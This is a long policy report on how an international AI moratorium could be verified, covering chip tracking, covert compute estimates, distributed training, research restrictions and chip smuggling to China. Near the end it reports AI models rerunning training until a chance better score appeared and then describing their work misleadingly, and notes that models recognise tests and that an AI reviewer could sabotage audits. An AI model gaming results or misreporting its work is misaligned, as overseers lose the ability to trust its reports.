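There are far fewer places to watch at the start of the supply chain. Leading AI chips need TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Inspectors could count components at each stage of production and check that workers destroy the defective ones. They would then know how many new chips exist, but not what the buyers plan to do with them.

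Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of monitoring technically feasible now and point out that governments could halt production if the monitoring failed. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous AI, a secret factory would be easier to build, but it would still be larger and more conspicuous than the data centers it supplied.

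Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Most of the missing chips are probably unrelated to a secret project, because owners resell or scrap chips and may keep poor records. Sales records also don't establish where a chip is now, but manufacturers and dealers already have them, so governments could start collecting them before a treaty took effect.

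Orders for cooling plants, transformers and servers might expose a project before its chips arrive. This would work best for the largest sites, because a 1-megawatt data center can use standard cooling systems much like those hospitals buy. Analysts had the same problem with Iraq's calutrons, whose parts were ordinary goods. Financial investigators could also look for unexplained spending. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that large purchases of AI hardware are easy to detect when private organizations make them in market economies, but this does not cover governments with secret budgets.

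The staff of a covert project could reveal more than any of its equipment, because they would know its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. The others use security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The report treats satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to these.

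Governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews quickly because they need no new technology, whereas the hardware methods still need substantial research. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Biopreparat's large workforce did little to expose it.

AI research may involve fewer people than biological weapons programs did. In the draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) team estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of a group that small. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project, but could also have retired or moved to a company that keeps its work private.

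### Why several authors would track chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both chips and data centers but rely mainly on tracking chips. They think a secret data center may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A project might also spread work on one model across several data centers, so inspectors looking for a single giant building could miss it. AI chips are also more closely tied to AI than data centers are, since a data center may not contain any.

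Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considered a national project drawing 7.4 gigawatts and concluded that chips would limit it more than power would. A large country could therefore spare the electricity for a much smaller secret project, but it would have more trouble getting the chips if every factory and dealer had to account for them.

A count of missing chips limits how many a covert project could have, even when nobody knows where they are. If 19.9 million of 20 million chips are in monitored buildings, a covert project can have at most the other 100,000, unless it has a secret source of chips. Satellite searches can't set such a limit, because failing to find a building doesn't prove that there isn't one.

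Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could begin this immediately if they granted one another access. The second way is for new chips to report their own locations by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away a chip is. This would reveal much less to foreign inspectors, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Rahman notes that current chips lack this feature and that engineers could not add it to many of them. This method would therefore miss many chips already in use until they wore out.

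The first count of chips would matter most, because if inspectors then followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a covert project could use only the chips that the first count had missed.

### How much computing power might escape

A member of MIRI's team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft, but stressed that nobody really knows. Even the high figure may be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would be difficult to trace, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Neither number directly contradicts the guess, because a serious international search would presumably find many of those chips.

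The computing power and electricity involved are easier to calculate. Suppose a hidden project runs its H100s all year at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and each chip accounts for 1.3 kilowatts. That allows for servers, networking and cooling as well as the 700 watts the chip itself uses. With 10,000 chips, the yearly total would be

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

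| | 10,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 13 MW | 650 MW |
| Computation per year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Time to reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit | 2.9 days | 83 minutes |
| Training runs the size of GPT-5's per year | about 2 | about 95 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate, which Rahman cites, that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the comparison probably makes a hidden project look closer to the current frontier than it would be. Even so, the smaller project could break the draft's limit more than a hundred times a year. It would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in two more permissive proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, while the larger project would take about two months.

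Monitors would have a much better chance of finding the larger project than the smaller one. A single site with 500,000 H100s would be comparable to a large commercial AI data center and very hard to hide from satellites. Its 650 megawatts would exceed the capacity of any of the American cryptocurrency mines. If half a million chips were missed in the count, though, they would probably be spread across more than one building. The smaller project would use only slightly more than the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's program began to work reliably.

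The smaller project would also be much less likely to build ASI. Developers use computation for experiments, generating data and running finished models, as well as for final training runs. A project with only enough computation for about two GPT-5-sized training runs a year would have little left for anything else.

These calculations use today's chips and methods. Rahman assumes that under the draft moratorium software would still improve by 50 percent a year and hardware by 6 percent, which together come to about 1.6 times. Rahman measures the hardware gain by cost, but if power needs fell at the same overall rate, a project could match today's results with far less electricity:

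| Years from now | Power to match 10,000 H100s today | Power to match 500,000 H100s today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 MW | 650 MW |
| 2 | 5 MW | 254 MW |
| 5 | 1.2 MW | 62 MW |
| 10 | 0.1 MW | 6 MW |

The larger project would fall below 10 megawatts after about nine years. If algorithms alone kept improving threefold a year, as they have in the past, this would take less than four years.

A project with a fixed stock of chips would not necessarily use less power each year. It could keep them all running and get more from them, so its site would stay just as visible while becoming more dangerous. The table shows how small a site inspectors would eventually need to be able to find.

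A covert project's chips would also wear out, and a moratorium would make them hard to replace. The MIRI team member therefore expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall, though it is unclear how quickly. Rahman cites a training run in which Meta recorded 419 hardware failures on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, or about one for every six years of chip use. Technicians can repair some faults, so this rate is a weak guide to how long a hidden stock would last.

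### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* contains the most detailed attempt to estimate how a covert AI program would fare. Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters published it in July 2026 as a scenario, *AI 2040*, with a supplement on covert projects. In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips to sites that both can inspect. They then keep developing AI under a shared limit on capabilities and delay superintelligence until about 2040. The plan is a slowdown with a long pause in the middle, so its estimates don't transfer directly to a moratorium.

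Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who did some of the writing for the forecasters' plan, says that most chips are in data centers too large to hide. Under the plan, investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The post reports that the two governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The supplement estimates how much AI computing power China could obtain without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its monitoring plan well. The estimate is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure falls in that range. The 1.5 percent left over in the *Astral Codex Ten* account is just above the top of that range.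 A co-author's post, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, puts the median at roughly 0.5 percent and suggests that the United States could probably divert a similar share.

Unambiguous evidence is a demanding standard. American analysts might strongly suspect a diversion long before they could prove it, as they did with North Korea's uranium program. The estimate also covers only chip diversion. Investigators would have more chances to detect the project once it was running, and the forecasters assess those separately.

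In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That is the top of MIRI's range, but only 0.25 percent of the world's total of about 200 million. If the world's stock did grow that much, inspectors could become better at finding chips and still miss more of them. Missing half a percent of the chips would mean missing 100,000 if the stock were 20 million, but a million if it were 200 million. This is an argument for counting chips soon, or for limiting how many are made.

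To estimate how fast a covert project would advance, the forecasters assume that computing power is a major driver of AI research. They think that having ten times less of it would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower. Their 80 percent range is 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so the covert project has 200 times less than all the open projects combined. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, its progress would be slower by a factor of

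6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62

An intelligence explosion that would take a year with all the legal research chips would therefore take about 62 years in secret, or between 18 and 120 years across the forecasters' range. A project that had kept 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need about 15 years, which fits the report in Astral Codex Ten that such a project would take more than a decade.

The calculation depends heavily on its starting assumptions. If an intelligence explosion would take only three months at full speed, the project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need less than four years. It would also need less time if AI was already close to superintelligence when the deal began. The forecasters attribute much of their uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving today.

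A covert project could also copy ideas from legal ones. In the scenario, companies publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders can check them for safety. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that about 38 percent of all progress would then leak to covert projects in a usable form, compared with 7 percent under very strict secrecy. The post's table labels its figures for algorithms as the share "defended", but the totals add up only if they are the share that leaks. Much of the legal progress in the scenario relies on adding more chips, because covert projects can't download chips as they can algorithms.

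Under a moratorium, a covert project would have little new research to copy, but the legal projects would not be advancing either. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, a covert project has to catch up with rivals that are still improving and have hundreds of times as many chips.

The forecasters think a project with half a million H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered, though they are less sure of this without new technology. They expect that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can check a computer's activity without revealing its secrets will settle whether a country is hiding such a project. Neither is available now, and a government could refuse to let foreigners test its officials with a lie detector. The co-author still estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to respond. The same post gives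 a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. Both are personal estimates, but they come from people who favor the plan.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer training methods need much less communication, so chips at separate sites can work on the same model over the internet. This worries people who design treaties because every site could be smaller than the registration limit. Satellites and power records would be of little help in finding such small sites, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was connected to any other.

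MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) examined whether distributed training would defeat the draft moratorium. The practice is illegal under the draft, which counts chips networked for the same job as a single cluster, however far apart they are. The study concluded that the original rules would have been difficult to enforce, and recommended the limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory that now appears beside the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. With the memory limit, a violator would need about five times as many sites, because memory restricts how large a model each site can handle.

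MIRI's April study says the change would nearly double the violator's costs. Rahman's full paper, from May, estimates an increase of roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep an AI operation secret by spreading it across several sites. It expects governments to count existing chips when the treaty begins, leaving few to divert. The count would be more useful against a distributed operation, which would need more chips than a single data center because it would be less efficient. Many technicians would have to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it in return for protection and a reward. Challenge inspections might also turn up evidence at one site that led to the others.

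Rahman's paper is more cautious about governments than about private groups:

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Whistleblower programs score poorly against states because a foreign government's reward is hard to collect from inside a closed country. Rahman recommends combining all of these measures except traffic monitoring, and adding ordinary intelligence work. None would be enough alone against a determined state, but Rahman concludes that together they would make such operations detectable again.

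The argument about technicians depends on the size of the model. The April study refers to tens of thousands of sites, while Rahman's scenarios range from a handful to several thousand. Rahman estimates that hardware for a model just above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost less than $2 million. A small company could afford that, and a few people could look after the hardware. Hardware for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, and a project that large would need a large workforce and leave many purchase records.

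A model just over the legal limit would not be superintelligent. DeepSeek-V3, which has been publicly available since 2024, is already over it. Small violations would matter more if algorithms improved until 10²⁴ FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model, or if frequent cheating made governments lose confidence in the treaty.

Nobody has shown that the method works at the largest scales. The biggest published training run of this type that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than half the draft's limit and about 1/200 of the paper's largest case. Rahman considers it well established that such training could exceed the draft's limit, but calls the figures beyond 10²⁶ FLOP highly uncertain. Google and other companies are still improving these methods for their own data centers, so the results could soon be out of date.

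## The research record: how small a hidden AI effort could be

A covert project could operate from a small site if its researchers kept finding better algorithms. The draft moratorium would let anyone own up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them, so it matters how much AI research a group could do with that hardware. Published papers on past discoveries partly answer this.

### What past innovations cost

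*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett, who works at MIRI, took them from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. These were among the best downloadable models, and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett included any innovation that the developers had used or credited as an inspiration, however obscure.

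For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP needed to train every model in the original paper's experiments and calculated the combined speed of the chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than 8 H100s. Half also took less computation than training OpenAI's GPT-2 model, which took about 10²¹ FLOP.

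Barnett's figures also show how long 16 H100s would take to repeat the original experiments, at the speed the draft assumes:

| Innovation | Computation | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 42 minutes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a transformer (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size against data (2022) | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP | 77 days |
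| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once (2024) | 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |

Multi-token prediction needed the most computing power of any innovation in the catalog, and a patient group with an unregistered cluster would have had enough for it. MIRI estimates from the same data that the draft's chip limits alone would have blocked only about a third of the innovations.

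These figures understate the computation that research takes. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often used far more computation to confirm that an idea worked in large models. Barnett found hardware speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the other 13 include ten of the twelve that used the most computation. The share that needed fewer than 8 H100s may therefore be below half. But the researchers had little reason to limit their computation. Under a ban they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

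Nine innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they were more efficient ways to do the same arithmetic. Two of them still needed the equivalent of more than 300 H100s for testing, but these were methods for spreading a training run over many chips, which a small covert group would rarely need.

The computation used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that took almost none. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and chip limits would obstruct much more research. But part of the growth may reflect researchers using the extra chips they had. The catalog also ends in 2024 and omits the later stages of training, where developers have since made large gains.

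### Innovations that pay off at scale

An algorithmic discovery that takes little compute to make is less useful to a covert project if it works well only in large models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain in small models and found only a fraction of it.

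The researchers defined an innovation's gain as the factor by which it reduces the computation needed for a given performance. To measure it, they removed modern components from a small transformer and recorded how much more computation the model then needed. The innovations they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Including published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

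Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated an advantage of 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule added 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold:

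352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Most of the gain therefore came from two innovations that become more valuable as models grow. If progress depends on scale in this way, a limit on chips would also slow improvement in algorithms. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, half the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After five years at the threefold rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only 41. At the slower rate, it would need more than 1,200, and those chips would draw over a megawatt.

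This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because the 2023 scale is small by the draft's standards. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in nine or ten days, so a covert group would already have the transformer's full 352-fold advantage. It would have more trouble finding new ideas that help only in much larger models, because such ideas can look unimpressive in small tests. Practitioners also report that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large ones.

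The 352-fold figure is also a long extrapolation. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they did not study innovations after 2023 or the training methods behind recent reasoning models.

Both studies include the transformer, which took very little compute to discover and became very valuable at scale. Limits on chips would not have prevented its discovery. Neither study can rule out another breakthrough of that kind, or a different kind of AI that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues worry that such a sudden jump would give inspectors no warning. They also point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

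Over time, governments would find it harder to guess what a hidden group could have achieved. One suggestion is for inspectors to run a closely supervised project of their own, with as many chips as they think a cheat might have. MIRI is undecided. Such a project resembles the test break-ins that companies use to check their security, but it could also mean that "the good guys should chase a ghost off a cliff".

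### How many people matter

Until recently, AI research also needed people with rare skills. MIRI's narrowest estimate is a few hundred critical researchers, among about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. Its broader estimates include about 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences, around a million who work for the relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions who may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

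An intelligence agency could keep track of where 500 people work, and perhaps 5,000, but not tens of millions. MIRI's gut estimate is that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. Even at that rate, the hardware needed for a given model would shrink to about a sixth over five years. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

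Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work and contact with foreign colleagues. A moratorium would put many AI researchers out of work at once, and a covert program could hire them. But a list of today's experts would become less useful during a ban that lasted decades, because a government could train new ones in secret.

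### Checking limits on research

Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft moratorium, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing restricted research. Eight are for hidden projects, twelve for organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five for monitored chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would work best against hidden projects.

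The model for whistleblowers is the program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants can stay anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation. A whistleblower program for AI could combine such rewards with the asylum that the draft promises. It would need its own fund, since a government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine. Rewards could also attract fabricated reports like Curveball's, so inspectors would have to check each one they receive.

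Leaders could help by telling their officials to report violations. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. A similar public order from a head of government would give potential informants some protection, though a leader who had approved a covert program could issue the order and then punish anyone who obeyed it.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors interview staff at the sites they inspect. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interviews to prevent abuse, but a researcher is unlikely to expose a secret government project in front of an observer from that government.

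Lie detectors would not solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Even with a better test, most of the people who failed would be innocent, because so few researchers would be guilty. If 100 of 20,000 researchers worked on a covert project, a test that was right 90 percent of the time would flag 90 of them and 1,990 innocent researchers. Scher would use such results only as a reason to investigate further.

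Search warrants could produce firmer evidence, because researchers usually keep notes, code and records of experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search, to prevent both lax policing by the host and overreach by foreigners. This might avoid the vetoes that the draft gives America and China over challenge inspections, provided that neither country could veto the judge's decisions. Officials could still warn the target, and searchers would need to know where to look.

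### Auditors and automated review

Organizations that used to build frontier models could have auditors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. MIRI imagines OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products around existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors making sure it does nothing else.

The closest thing to a trial of this idea is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's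 research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The auditors therefore learned things that the public report had not made clear. However, Anthropic had invited them and could remove confidential information from what they published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Treaty auditors would have to persuade rival governments, which might not accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Much of the removed evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, so even good access would not settle every dispute.

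Automated code review would reveal fewer secrets to inspectors, because an AI system would read an organization's code, experiment logs and research documents and alert them only when it found a possible violation. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. Inspectors would have to confirm that the system had seen all the code, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the search. The system would also miss any work done on an undeclared computer.

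Inspectors could also test an organization's models for unexplained improvement, which might be a sign of forbidden research. But models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Some of the other methods would intrude heavily on researchers' lives. Scher's list includes installing monitoring software on work computers and having staff work in secure offices without personal devices. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarians could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that ASI could give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology. That is a reason to accept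 some surveillance, but it would not protect researchers from a government that abuses these powers.

American law already restricts some research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons design is secret by default, even when private citizens produce it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from publishing or using inventions that affect national security. Courts have not settled whether the nuclear rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* that might have decided the question.

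Nuclear weapons design is also easier to define than research that makes AI more capable. MIRI admits that it has no good working definition of restricted research, and Scher's catalog leaves the question open. Until governments agree on a definition, auditors and code reviewers will not know exactly what to look for.

### When AI does the research

Many of these methods rely on people who might talk, leave or attract attention, and AI is taking over more of their work. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AI systems that write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects, the systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

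METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon.

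If AI did most of the work, a covert project would need far fewer staff. Suppose each employee has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 87 percent with 200 employees and 18 percent with 20. Loyalty and fear would make employees' decisions less independent, as they probably did in the Soviet biological program, but a smaller staff would still have fewer potential informants and leave fewer suspicious absences at other laboratories. In Scher's view, a covert project now needs both experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI is good enough at research.

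Automation would also give inspectors some advantages. They could monitor everything an AI system reads and writes, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person that closely. On declared chips, automated classifiers could detect AI systems doing forbidden research, much as companies now look for users trying to make biological weapons. But users can disguise their requests. Running a finished model also takes relatively few chips, so the method would give strong assurance only if inspectors had found nearly every relevant cluster.

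Scher would prefer to prevent AI systems from becoming good enough to automate AI research. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research ability. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and such rules would come too late for existing models. Scher also doubts that companies could stop a well-equipped state from stealing a model.

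A small hidden group would still have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. METR found nothing likely to stop Anthropic's acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic has far more chips than such a group would.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, provides better evidence about what a small project could do. Owen and Bye gave two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training.

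Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then described their work misleadingly. A covert project would still need experts to catch such errors, and inspectors would also have to check an AI code reviewer's findings. Newer models came closer to the human result, but they had probably learned the method from their training data. Owen and Bye expect further progress, and say the latest models already do far better than those of a year earlier would have. The 3,000 hours of chip time equal about eight days on 16 chips, so a group with an unregistered cluster could repeat the experiment with every new model it obtained.

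## Field evidence: chip smuggling and tests of verification equipment

A covert AI project that outgrew its unregistered cluster would need more chips, which other governments would be trying to keep from it. Buyers in China have been in a similar position since October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest real-world test of a chip ban, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale.

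### How many chips smugglers took to China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS, 2025). The plausible range was wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central estimate, these chips provided about 10 percent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year.

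Epoch AI reached its later figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by combining two calculations. The first starts from 12 alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which are taken from indictments and news investigations and total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second covers the gray market inside China, multiplying the number of dealers (roughly 40 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had made a similar estimate in 2025.

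| Estimate | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from cases of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The CNAS figure is lower here than its count of 140,000 because many of the chips were older and slower than the H100.

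The diversion estimate depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged amount, so one more large discovery could change the estimate greatly. Epoch AI averaged two calculations, which made the combined range narrower than the range from either one. That would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated, but both rely on some of the same news reports.

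### The main prosecutions

The largest case involves employees of Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that could not have stored or used so many, and say brokers took most of them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly arrived in April and May 2025. Journalists had separately raised questions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud computing company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 when it cataloged the company's equipment.

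On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department connected the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. It charged a Chinese electronics executive with conspiring to divert servers while working on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Prosecutors say he used his own companies to hide the real buyer. They also allege that replicas replaced the servers during American inspections, after the real ones had left for China, as The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate, so its list may count some chips twice if prosecutors are right.

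A treaty's first census of chips could be fooled by replicas too. Counting servers and reading their labels does not establish that they contain working chips. It would be better to switch on a random sample and give each server a calculation that only the real hardware could finish in time. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions one inspection that involved 2,107 servers. If replicas were common, a random sample of a few dozen would probably be enough to find them, as with containers in a nuclear store.

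The same article describes front companies, relabeled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia. American officials have responded by requiring licenses for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some American-owned businesses. Federal agents have also arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

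Investigators can find some smuggling routes without spies or inspectors. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three likely routes into China, one of them through university purchases. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

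Nvidia was slow to accept that its chips were being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, though smugglers evidently shipped servers through front companies despite their weight. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

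Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a smuggler often exposes earlier deals. That helps prosecutors, but a moratorium would need faster detection. Prosecutors were still filing new charges in December 2026 over the Super Micro servers that arrived in the spring of 2025. The whole alleged shipment came to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed the draft moratorium assumes, a cluster of that size would exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours.

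### How a moratorium would change the trade

Today's smugglers have advantages that a moratorium could remove. China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so dealers advertise them online, and American newspapers found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Chinese companies can also usually rent chips legally in foreign data centers. Even the United States allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If China joined a moratorium, all of this would become illegal in both countries.

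Chips would also be easier to follow under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because inspectors would record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored building. At present, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and most of these steps happen outside the United States. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls as having extremely constrained resources.

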